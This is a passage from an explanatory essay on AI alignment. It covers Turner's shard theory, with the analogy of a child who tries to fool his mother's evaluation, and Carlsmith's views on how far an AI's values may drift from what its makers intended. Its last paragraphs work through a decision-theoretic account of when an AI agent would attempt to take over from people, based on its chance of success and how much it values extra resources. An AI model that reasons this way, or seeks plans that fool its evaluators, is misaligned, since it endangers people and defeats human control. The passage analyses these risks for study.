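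Turner thinks this is a problem mainly for agents that aim for a high evaluation. He compares two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he has a reason to look for anything that would fool her. The other cares about working hard. He may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he doesn't look for plans that would fool him, because being fooled would mean doing less work. Turner thinks an agent with a diamond shard would be like the second child, and would avoid thinking that it expected to mislead it about diamonds.

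Turner also thinks that values can vary quite a lot and still lead to similar results. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably study, get good marks and learn something. He thinks of a love of candy as thousands of small influences. A person who lost one of them, such as the tendency to salivate on hearing the word "candy" when hungry, would still love candy.

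This is a good reply to the claim that a value has to be perfect before it can guide an agent at all. It helps less when the agent's value differs from the one its makers wanted. The two pupils behave alike partly because studying is the main way to get either good grades or an education. If someone offered them a pill that guaranteed top marks but taught them nothing, the first might take it and the second might refuse. A very powerful agent would have many more ways to get what it values without providing what its makers wanted. Turner himself says that a superintelligence would kill people if it didn't care about them and optimised the whole future hard.

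It is an open question how much two sets of values can differ before they lead to very different results. Carlsmith suspects that imagining AI systems that want only paperclips makes the danger look too certain, since paperclips have almost nothing to do with what people want. If a system has slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness, it is much less clear how hard it would have to pursue them before people found the results terrible. He also thinks that even a small concern for how things go by other people's standards could prevent much of the loss. For example, an agent with such a concern might let people keep the Earth because it would give up very little by doing so.

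How much an agent values additional resources also affects whether it would try to take over. Suppose it can leave people in charge and keep 1 per cent of all resources, or attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the value it places on resources is proportional to their amount, it does better on average by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of resources gives it 99 per cent of what it wants, it should try only when its chance is above 99 per cent.

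An agent made of many shards could easily be in the second position. Most of its shards might be satisfied by very little, while one shard with 1 per cent of the total weight always favoured getting more. The agent would then leave people in charge while a takeover carried a real risk of failure. But if it became powerful enough to be almost sure of winning, that one shard could change its decision.
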